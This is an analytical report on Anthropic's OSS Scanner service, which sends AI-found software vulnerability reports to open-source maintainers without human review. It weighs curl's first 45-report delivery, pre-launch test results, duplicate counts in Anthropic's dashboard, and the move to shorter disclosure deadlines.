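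Other agents then cross-check the findings, and Anthropic emails them to the project in a bundle. Each report contains a reproducer and an explanation. Where possible, it also includes a proposed patch and a bisection, which is a search for the change that introduced the flaw. The search tests a version from the middle of the project's history, discards the half that can't contain the change, and repeats. With 30,000 recorded changes, this takes about 15 tests. Knowing which change introduced the flaw saves the maintainers work when they write the advisory.

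curl's first delivery, in November, shows what a bundle looks like. One automated email announced 45 security vulnerabilities, and the attached archive held a separate text file for each, along with the reproducers and, in many cases, patches. curl's own disclosure policy asks people not to report vulnerabilities by email, because the team loses track of the messages and can't easily publish them afterwards. A project that joins has to move the findings into its own tracker, and Stenberg's team used a script to help with the material.

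Later scans look for new flaws and for old ones that earlier scans missed. Their frequency depends on demand and how widely the project is used, among other things. A finding on the candidate list could wait for months while the project's code changed. A project that gets its reports as soon as the scan ends is less likely to be told about flaws it has already fixed.

### Terms of the service

Unreviewed findings have no 90-day deadline. If someone later validates a finding through Anthropic's usual disclosure process, a 90-day period may begin when the maintainers learn of it. A deadline puts pressure on maintainers to act before the finding is published. That would be unfair when the report may be wrong, and impractical if dozens of reports arrived on the same day with the same deadline.

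Cornelißen accepts this reasoning but points out that if a real flaw gets lost in a pile of reports, it has no due date and nobody follows it up. The report stays in a mailbox and in Anthropic's database, and nobody tells the software's users. As a safeguard in the standard process, Anthropic's current policy is to try an external coordinator if a maintainer does not respond within 15 days, and to publish when the disclosure window closes. For an unreviewed finding, these time limits can start only after a person validates it, and the service exists because too few people are available to do that.

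Project Zero introduced its deadline to put pressure on software makers that were slow to fix flaws. Projects that sign up for OSS Scanner have shown that they want the reports, so they may need less pressure. But a project that signs up in October may still not have time to fix a flaw in January.

A project can pause the service by adding one line to its configuration file, or leave by deleting its folder. It then goes back to receiving only reports from the standard process. Pausing lets volunteers stop new reports from the service during a busy release or an illness, but does not affect those already in the mailbox.

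According to Cornelißen, the legal terms make maintainers responsible for checking every report and patch before changing anything. Anthropic warns that a report may describe something that is not a vulnerability, and that a patch may be incomplete or break something else. It accepts no liability for what follows from a report, and caps its total liability at $1,000. Free software usually comes without any warranty too, but the maintainers who receive these free reports also contribute their labour.

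The terms also require projects to keep the reports confidential until they have fixed the flaw. This conflicts with curl's newer rules for flaws of low and medium severity. Stenberg (2026) explains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that curl asks reporters to file these flaws as public issues so that anyone can help assess them and write the advisory. A project cannot ask for such outside help with a confidential report.

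### The test of 97 findings

Before the launch, Anthropic asked penetration testers, who look for weaknesses in software by attacking it with permission, to assess 97 high- and critical-severity findings from an early version of the scanner. The findings came from 48 projects. The testers also check Anthropic's ordinary reports. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals, which assume the 97 were a random sample of the scanner's serious findings.

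| Testers' verdict | Findings | Share | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met the standard for an ordinary disclosure | 85 | 87.6% | 80% to 93% |
| Real, but a duplicate | 11 | 11.3% | 6% to 19% |
| Invalid | 1 | 1.0% | under 6% |

The duplicates repeated either a known issue or another of the scanner's findings. The dashboard would count them as true positives, so the comparable rate is 96 out of 97, or 99%. In May, reviewers confirmed 90.6% of the candidates that Claude rated high or critical. If the scanner had been no more accurate than that, the chance of at most one invalid report among 97 would have been less than one in a thousand.

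The improvement probably wasn't due to luck. One reason may be that agents had cross-checked the scanner's findings, while Anthropic counts candidates before any triage. The scanner may also have used a stronger model, or Anthropic may have chosen projects that suited the scanner. The test can't distinguish between these explanations.

The ranges are somewhat too narrow because the findings were not independent. There were about two per project, and a model that gets a project's threat model wrong is likely to repeat the mistake. If findings from the same project were always right or wrong together, the test would amount to 48 independent checks, and the range for the first row would widen to about 75% to 94%. Even 75% is far better than what curl received in 2025.

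Cornelißen raises two other limits. Testers working for Anthropic, rather than the maintainers, checked the results, and they assessed an early version. For the running service, Anthropic has said only that it expects a true positive rate above 90%.

The test's lack of medium and low findings matters most to maintainers, because most of what Claude finds is in those two categories. Of the 45 vulnerabilities in curl's first delivery, the scanner rated 44 low and one medium, so the test covered none of them. Low-severity findings are also harder to judge. An overflow that gives an attacker control of a mail server is clearly a vulnerability, but whether a crash after an unusual sequence of commands counts as one depends on what the project has promised.

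The three verdicts also don't show whether the testers agreed with Claude's severity ratings, and a real finding could still be less urgent than its rating suggested. Anthropic acknowledged at the launch that maintainers had complained about inflated ratings, and that the scanner sometimes misunderstood what a project considered an attack.

### What maintainers said

Anthropic supported the launch with statements from maintainers who had already received its reports. Todd Ouska of wolfSSL gave the most useful one because it included numbers. Ouska said that 72 of 74 reports were valid and five became CVEs. This 97% validity rate is close to the testers' result, but here the code's maintainers judged the reports.

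However, only about one report in fifteen led to a CVE. The other 67 valid reports may have described ordinary bugs, duplicates or flaws too minor for an advisory. They can still be worth fixing, but someone had to read them all to find the five that led to CVEs. Ouska was probably counting one batch, since Anthropic's November dashboard lists 13 CVE numbers for wolfSSL.

Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation called the reports from about 18 months earlier appalling, but said Anthropic's, including the raw ones, were as good as those from people and sometimes better. When one came with a working exploit, he said, it was "basically job done for an engineer as you can verify it right away". This is a strong argument against paying a firm to verify the same finding, but it applies only to findings that come with an exploit and to projects that, like OpenSSL, have engineers to run it.

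Stenberg credited the scanner with finding "one of the worst curl vulnerabilities reported in the last few years". He had been unimpressed by Mythos Preview in May, so his praise carries more weight than an early enthusiast's. A single severe flaw is little evidence of the average report's quality, but it shows why an overworked project might accept a long list of minor ones.

Anthropic chose which statements to publish, and maintainers who found the reports useless had less reason to provide one. The projects are also unusual because companies employ developers to work on wolfSSL and OpenSSL, and curl has an experienced security team. Cornelißen adds the PostgreSQL database to the list of projects that can already keep up with serious reports. The statements are good evidence that raw findings can be useful to teams like these, but weak evidence about whether they would help a library with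 two volunteers. Anthropic doesn't recommend the service to such a project unless it is keeping up.

### Whether the checking only moves

Cornelißen's main objection is that OSS Scanner only moves the bottleneck, because the volunteers who have to write the fixes must now also check the model's findings, a job Anthropic itself can't keep up with.

This burden depends more on the number of reports than on how many are wrong. At curl in 2025, each report took 1.5 to 12 hours, and the team spent roughly 30 to 230 hours on failed reports for each genuine one. If the scanner's findings did as well as in the test, there would be about one unsuitable report for every seven suitable ones, and the time spent on unsuitable reports would fall to between 12 minutes and 1.7 hours for each suitable one. The two standards differ, since curl decided for itself what was genuine, but the improvement is too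 large for that difference to explain all of it.

Correct reports also take time to read. At curl's 2025 speed, wolfSSL's 74 reports would have taken between 110 and 890 hours. Even 110 hours would take two volunteers more than four months at three hours a week each, before they fixed anything. A good reproducer makes the work faster, but probably not fast enough for them.

A firm's check would have saved only part of this time, because careful maintainers recheck reports anyway. They also know things that a firm doesn't. Stenberg writes that over the last few years, curl's team could quickly rate more than 90% of submissions below high severity. In the November ledger, the outside firms nearly always agreed with Claude's ratings, while maintainers often gave lower ones. Deciding whether a flaw matters to a project therefore still required the maintainers' judgement. The firms were more useful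 for confirming that a bug exists, but a reproducer can often do that by itself.

Anthropic responds to the objection by saying that joining is optional and that it built the service for projects "already able to keep up with verified high/critical vulnerability reports". On the same page, it tells eligible projects that signing up has little downside. The two pieces of advice don't fit together well, because an overwhelmed project can be eligible, and a large bundle of unreviewed reports is a downside for that project.

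In Cornelißen's view, the advice also means that the service helps those who need it least. A project with a security team gets its findings at once, while a library that two people maintain after work stays in the slow queue. That is a fair description, but projects in the slow queue could benefit too, because the firms no longer have to check findings for projects that do it themselves. At 30 reviews a day, the firms would have needed more than five months to check the 4,824 findings that Anthropic had sent directly by 2 October. The time saved is much smaller, however, because many of those findings were minor and the firms might not have reached them for years.

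The advice also assumes that a project's capacity is stable. curl was one of the best-organised projects on Anthropic's list of supporters, yet on 20 October Stenberg wrote that all its key maintainers were "strained, overloaded and brought to the brink of what we can muster". He expected the flood of reports to continue for several months at least. A project can meet the standard when it signs up and fall below it a few weeks later because of reports from other people.

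### Other ways to get findings checked

Anthropic could have kept the human check and hired more reviewers. The firms would have needed to review about 153 candidates a day, five times their actual rate, to clear the 23,316 unreviewed candidates within a year while keeping up with new ones at September's rate of 89 a day. Most of the extra work would have gone into confirming minor findings. However, for projects without a security team, no other available option replaces a human reviewer, and Anthropic could use any additional review capacity for those projects first.

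Machines can do more of the checking, and OSS Scanner already relies on this, but a strict filter also rejects real flaws. Suppose a model produces 100 findings, of which 91 are real. A second agent rejects nine in ten of the false findings, but also one in twenty of the real ones. About 87 findings remain, and 99% of them are real, much as in the test of the 97. The filter has removed eight false alarms and also four or five real flaws, which nobody will hear about unless a later scan finds them again. A test of only the findings a scanner sends can't measure this loss.

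An agent that shares the first model's assumptions will repeat some of its mistakes. It can run the libsatchel reproducer and confirm the crash, but if both agents treat the configuration file as writable by strangers, the second will confirm a vulnerability that doesn't exist. A written threat model helps because it gives the agents information that the code lacks. The Apache Software Foundation built an audit pipeline with three levels of model, in which the lightest filters findings at high volume. Discarding weak findings early this way takes less compute, but the stronger models then examine only what the lightest one passes on.

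TNW (2026) reported that when Anthropic used another programme to open scans with Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders in August, a person had to review and approve every patch. In OSS Scanner the maintainer has that role, so a false report wastes time but doesn't by itself damage the software.

Scanning more slowly would be the simplest remedy. There is little reason to scan a project months before anyone can deal with the results, because a queued finding protects nobody and becomes less accurate as the code changes. But slower scans by Anthropic would not slow down attackers or other researchers who use similar models. OSS Scanner lets each project stop its own reports without stopping everyone else's, which is a version of this remedy.

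OpenAI and Google have handled the same problem differently. OpenAI's Codex Security, released as a research preview in March 2026, drafts a threat model that a project's developers can edit. Where possible, it tests suspected flaws in a sandbox before showing them to the developers. This approach is close to OSS Scanner's, but Codex Security's findings usually go to customers who chose to scan their own code. A Google spokesperson said in August 2025 that Big Sleep, the company's agent for finding vulnerabilities, found and reproduced each flaw by itself, but that a human expert checked it before Google reported it. Google's first published batch contained 20 flaws, few enough for an expert to check every one. With that few, Anthropic could have checked all its findings before sending them.

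## October to December 2026, when maintainers did the checking

curl joined OSS Scanner at the end of October, and its experience became the main public evidence of what happens when maintainers check the findings themselves. The first count looked bad for the service. On 9 November VulnCheck wrote that curl had rejected 19 of 34 published reports as vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and still had nine to assess.

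The count stopped at 34 because Stenberg was still publishing the reports. Anthropic's email of 5 November contained 45, and he filed each one as a public GitHub issue, spreading them over several days to avoid overloading the team. This follows curl's new policy of handling minor flaws in public, but it seems to conflict with the service's confidentiality terms. He mentions no complaint from Anthropic.

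### curl's verdict on 45 reports

By 18 November the team had reached a first verdict on every report, and Stenberg gave the results in *curl on OSS-Scanner*.

| curl's verdict | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability of low severity | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

The maintainers decided that 40 reports were not vulnerabilities, but 36 of them described real bugs. Only four reports in the whole delivery did not describe a real bug, so at least 15 of the 19 rejections in VulnCheck's count were probably real bugs too. The number of confirmed vulnerabilities fell from six to five, so the team did change some early verdicts.

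The completely wrong report had the problem backwards. A maintainer who applied its suggested change without checking would have replaced correct code with a version containing the vulnerability it warned about. The equivalent for libsatchel would be a report that attributes the overflow to a length check and recommends removing the check.

Stenberg concluded that the reports were of high quality but "way too eager to call them vulnerabilities". About 43% of the vulnerability reports curl received earlier in 2026 had described an ordinary bug, roughly half the share in this delivery. The 11% that were vulnerabilities fell below the year's average, but curl had also become stricter about low-severity vulnerabilities and now treats more far-fetched problems as ordinary bugs. This change could explain the whole difference, since two more confirmed vulnerabilities would have raised the share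 to the 15–16% that Stenberg reported in April.

Claude had rated 44 of the findings low and one medium. The maintainers agreed with only four of those ratings, lowered the medium one to low, and decided that the other 40 findings had no security severity. An outside firm might not have prevented this, because under the dashboard's definition of a valid finding, it could have confirmed all 41 real bugs and kept only four reports from reaching curl.

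Some of the patches proposed for the 41 bugs were almost exactly right, but more often somebody had to work through an overlong report and write the fix. By 18 November, 13 days after the email, the team had dealt with about 30 of the bugs, and 11 were still waiting. Nobody had yet analysed another 23 findings in the same delivery, which the scanner had classed as ordinary bugs.

Stenberg was less sure that the work had been worthwhile. The findings mostly described problems that no user had ever run into, whereas users usually report something that went wrong for them. He called the findings' severity trivial and wrote that curl might reconsider taking part if later deliveries were similar. At the team's 2025 speed of 1.5 to 12 hours per report, assessing nine reports to find one low-severity vulnerability would take about 14 to 108 hours. The reproducers probably made the work faster, but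 he doesn't say how long it took.

Projects can leave the service, but they can't safely ignore findings they have already received. Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, argues that curl would betray its users if it ignored proven vulnerabilities because an AI had found them. Several of the people involved also sell curl support, and their contracts oblige them to provide secure releases. So the team had reason to start on all 45 findings immediately, although Anthropic sets no deadline for unreviewed ones.

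### How the result compares with the pre-launch test

Before the launch, penetration testers working for Anthropic had found only one invalid report among 97. The curl delivery differed from that sample in almost every way.

| | Pre-launch test | curl's first delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Findings | 97 | 45 |
| Projects | 48 | 1 |
| Claude's severity ratings | All high or critical | 44 low, 1 medium |
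| Who judged them | Testers working for Anthropic | The project's maintainers |
| Real bugs | 96 (99%) | 41 (91%) |
| Worth handling as vulnerabilities | 85 (88%) | 5 (11%) |

The scanner was nearly as good at finding real bugs in curl. Of its 45 reports there, 91% described real bugs, which just meets Anthropic's expectation of more than 90%, although with so few reports the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 79% to 96%. If the scanner had been equally accurate on both groups, at least four of the five invalid reports would have fallen in curl's smaller group by chance only about one time in thirty. The scanner is therefore probably somewhat less reliable on minor findings, or on curl.

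The last row shows a much larger gap, and curl's stricter standard cannot explain it, because matching the test would have required 40 of the 45 reports to qualify. The two groups were partly answering different questions, since the testers decided whether a finding met Anthropic's standard for an ordinary disclosure and the maintainers decided whether it broke a promise that curl makes to its users. The main reason is probably severity. A flaw that gives an attacker control of a machine is a vulnerability by almost anyone's standard, while a low rating often means the case is close. A maintainer who signed up because of the 97-finding test would have had no warning of this.

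curl is also an unusual project to test a scanner on. Stenberg (2026), in *A curl audit by Aisle*, reports that the security company's AI tools had led to 35 published curl vulnerabilities in about a year, and that its audit was the fifth official one by outsiders. By mid-November the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, according to Stenberg, in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*. The severe flaw he had credited to Anthropic's scanner at the launch was not part of this delivery either, because curl had not yet enrolled. The 45 reports described what remained after many others had searched the same code. A project with less scrutiny behind it might receive more serious findings, and would probably have fewer people to deal with them.

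### Other projects

No other enrolled project seems to have published a comparable record by early December. The closest is wolfSSL's count from before the launch, which Cornelißen also quotes. Its maintainers found 72 of 74 reports valid, and five became CVEs. Across curl and wolfSSL, 113 of 119 reports (95%) were valid, and ten (8%) led to a vulnerability that the project acknowledged. This is a sample of only two projects, but their maintainers worked separately and got similar results. A maintainer could reasonably expect almost every report to be valid and about one in twelve to need an advisory.

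The number of enrolled projects is equally uncertain. The repository held nine two days after the launch, and Anthropic does not appear to have announced a total since. curl's application was pull request number 1191, but that number is only a very loose upper limit. GitHub numbers issues and pull requests in one sequence, which also includes rejected applications and changes to existing entries.

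GitHub and Microsoft checked findings themselves before contacting maintainers. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes their pilot, Codename MDASH, which began with thousands of unchecked findings from AI models. The companies privately sent 99 reports to the maintainers of six projects. The average of 16.5 per project is about a third of what curl received in one email. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, the companies reported fewer than one finding in twenty. Checking first saves maintainers a lot of reading, but the pilot reached only six projects, while 680 had received reports from Anthropic by November.

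### The dashboard of 2 November

Anthropic released its next totals three days before curl's delivery. The table's figures for 2 November come from Anthropic, except the remainder, which is the number of candidates minus the number of reviewed findings.

| Stage | 2 October | 2 November | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 29,439 | 37,966 | +8,527 |
| Reviewed | 6,123 | 6,376 | +253 |
| Unreviewed remainder | 23,316 | 31,590 | +8,274 |
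| Confirmed valid | about 5,600 to 5,770 | 6,009 | uncertain |
| Reported after review | 1,333 | 1,862 | +529 |
| Reported directly | 4,824 | 3,225 | −1,599 |
| Total reported | 6,157 | 5,087 | −1,070 |
| Acknowledged by the maintainer | more than 3,635 | 3,635 | fell |
| Patched upstream | 516 | 629 | +113 |
| Advisories published or assigned | 584 | 733 | +149 |

Over these 31 days Claude produced about 275 new candidates a day, three times September's rate. The firms reviewed about eight a day, roughly a quarter of their usual number, and the reviewed share of candidates fell from 20.8% to 16.8%. At eight a day, the firms would need more than ten years to review the rest, even if Claude produced no more.

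Anthropic gives no reason for either change. New models could explain part of the rise in candidates, since the total includes findings from several Mythos-class models and other Claude models. A stronger model finds more candidates and can search old projects again. Anthropic may also have added several months of scans at once, because it updates its public records in batches.

OSS Scanner may be another source. The service had been running for 25 days by 2 November, and Anthropic's definition of a candidate covers everything Claude produced "across the program". The issues Stenberg filed have identifiers beginning with ANT-2026, as in Anthropic's ledger, so the company probably records the service's findings in the same system.

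But if Anthropic counts the reports that the service had already sent as direct disclosures, they can explain little of the rise in candidates. The total of direct disclosures fell by 1,599. The whole ledger contained 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings, so even if Anthropic had removed all 2,073 from the direct total during October, it could have added at most 474 new direct reports, under 6% of the 8,527 new candidates. The service could have contributed more only through findings that Anthropic had not sent, including those that its agents rejected, or through reports that Anthropic left out of the direct total.

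Reviewing more likely slowed because the firms, which also write the reports for confirmed findings, spent more of their time on reports. The number of findings reported after review grew by at least 17 a day in October, compared with 6.5 a day from May to October. If the same people did both jobs, they did about 23 fewer reviews a day and wrote ten or eleven more reports, which would make writing a report roughly as much work as two reviews. As a result, the queue of confirmed findings that had not been reported by the reviewed route shrank slightly, to 4,147. This explanation is an inference from the totals, and the firms may instead have had fewer people available.

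The estimate of eight reviews a day may also be too low. If Anthropic removed some reviewed findings from its count during October, the firms must have done more than 253 new reviews for the count to rise by 253.

Projects patched about 3.6 reported flaws a day, close to the summer's 3.4. The patched share of reported findings rose from 8.4% to 12.4%, but more than half of that rise came from Anthropic counting fewer reports. The jump in candidates and the drop in reviews had little visible effect on repairs within the month, as one would expect if maintainers were already short of time.

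These totals were still the latest at the end of November, when EconoTimes cited them, and no new dashboard had appeared by the start of December. It is therefore too early to tell from the patch count whether OSS Scanner has led to more fixes.

### Bugs that Anthropic reported twice

The three totals for reported and acknowledged findings fell because Anthropic discovered that many of the findings it had reported duplicated its other findings. It marked the duplicates in the ledger and stopped counting them, along with some findings it had withdrawn.

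If Anthropic had reported the libsatchel overflow once for each of the two crashes it causes, and the two volunteers had answered both reports, the correction would lower the totals for reports and acknowledgements by one each, but the volunteers would still have spent time on the second report.

The total for direct reports fell by 1,599 in the month after 2 October, even though Anthropic may have sent new ones in that time. At least 33% of the 4,824 direct reports counted on 2 October were therefore duplicates or findings that Anthropic later withdrew. Reports that a firm had checked may have contained fewer duplicates, since the firms look at each finding before it goes out, but the total for those reports rose, so it doesn't show how many Anthropic removed.

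Anthropic did not mention correcting the number of candidates. If 22.5% of the 37,966 candidates were duplicates, as in the ledger, about 29,400 separate findings would remain, including false ones. At the one-third duplicate rate in the direct reports, the total would be about 25,300.

The share of repeats among candidates could be higher still. Anthropic initially missed the repeats in the ledger even though it had prepared those findings for reporting, and most candidates have had no such attention. Each new scan of the same project can also find old, unfixed bugs again in a slightly different form. Some of October's increase may therefore be bugs already on the list, but Anthropic has published nothing that shows how many.

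### VulnCheck's November analysis

Garrity saw the same duplicates as a sign of failure. In VulnCheck's November analysis, he wrote that the ledger held 1,654 of them (his table gives 1,670), up from two in September, along with 419 withdrawn findings and only 217 marked as fixed. He thought the rise confirmed his earlier warning that other people would find and fix the flaws while Anthropic's findings waited.

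Outsiders may well be finding the same bugs as Anthropic, but the 1,654 duplicates don't measure this, because they match other findings of Anthropic's own. The ledger counts a bug that outsiders already knew about as withdrawn. Withdrawals rose by only 174 between September and November, and not all of those were for known bugs.

He also wrote that only 15 more flaws had been fixed since September. But the ledger lags behind the dashboard, which showed 208 more patches between August and November. That is nearly fourteen times the ledger's figure, though still small compared with thousands of reports.

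VulnCheck also suspected a bug in the ledger, because the number of entries marked as disclosed looked too high. EconoTimes reports 5,087 such entries, while Garrity counted 4,866. Adding the 217 fixed entries to his count gives 5,083, so the larger number probably includes flaws that Anthropic had disclosed and projects had since fixed.

Poireault made the opposite kind of mistake when he covered the analysis, describing the 5,276 entries that were neither duplicates nor withdrawn as validated, unique vulnerabilities. Many had gone directly to maintainers without a firm checking them, so the ledger shows only that Anthropic had not yet marked them as duplicates or withdrawn.

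Garrity searches CVE records, GitHub advisories, changes to the Linux kernel and Anthropic's ledger for CVEs that he can attribute to the company. He had found 442, about 0.5% of the 93,450 published in 2026. Anthropic's dashboard lists 230 because it covers only findings in the ledger. Garrity's total will probably grow as more disclosure windows close, so it is a poor measure of how many serious flaws Claude has found.

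Only two of the 442 were known to have been used in attacks. One of them, CVE-2026-26980, let anyone without an account read the database of the publishing platform Ghost. Garrity cites the low number as a reason to doubt that the flaws are useful to attackers. But the number may also be low because private reporting got flaws fixed before anyone attacked them, or because some attacks went unnoticed, so it is weak evidence of how dangerous the other 440 were.

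Anthropic had not answered Poireault's request for comment when his article appeared on 11 November. The company's dashboard notes explain the duplicates but don't address Garrity's wider complaint that the service shifts work onto maintainers.

### Shorter disclosure windows

A week after VulnCheck's analysis, Anthropic announced that it would cut the deadline from 90 days to 30 for high and critical flaws and to 45 for the rest, starting with reports sent in 2027. Reports already open on 1 January keep their old deadlines.

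Anthropic argues that the risk of rediscovery is growing, but gives no rate. Its own duplicates offer some indirect support, because a model that keeps finding the same bugs makes it more plausible that a rival's model would find them too. This evidence is limited, since Claude models resemble each other more than they resemble a competitor's. Anthropic also argues that the older limits assumed people would write fixes at human speed, and that models can now help.

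If Anthropic is right about rediscovery, the argument applies even more strongly to unreported flaws. The disclosure window opens only when the maintainers receive a report, and a candidate can wait indefinitely before that. Suppose Claude found the libsatchel overflow on 1 May 2026, a firm didn't get to it until the winter, and the report went out on 15 January 2027. Suppose also that somebody else has a 5% chance of finding the flaw each month.

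| How Anthropic handles the flaw | Chance of rediscovery by the deadline |
|---|---|
| Reports it after 8.5 months, with a 90-day window | 45% |
| Reports it after 8.5 months, with a 30-day window | 39% |
| Reports it at once, with a 90-day window | 14% |

The 5% is invented, but at any constant rate the long wait before the report matters more than the length of the window. Most of the candidates waiting in October were already more than four months old. Anthropic's reasoning is therefore a good argument for sending findings early, as OSS Scanner does for enrolled projects. For all other projects, the shorter window does not reduce the wait before the report, which is the longest part of the delay.

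The new limits also don't cover unreviewed findings, and on 2 November only 37% of reports had been sent after review. If that share holds in 2027, the shorter windows will apply to little more than a third of what maintainers receive.

Maintainers who get a deadline will have less time to test a fix and plan a release. Anthropic promises guidance with each report and a patch where possible, and it offers eligible maintainers six free months of its Claude Ultra subscription. curl's experience suggests that the patches will sometimes help, but that people will still have to write many of the fixes. Anthropic will agree on a separate schedule for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure, and for flaws in a shared technical standard.

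A deadline also puts pressure on people only if it ends in publication. Project Zero's argument that few people could turn a published report into a working attack has weakened since Mythos Preview. Anthropic has not said how many of its serious reports are past the 90-day limit and still unpublished. As Zorz notes, those flaws have outlasted a deadline three times as long as the new one. Anthropic has given their maintainers 30 extra days, after which it plans to publish the flaws on its dashboard.
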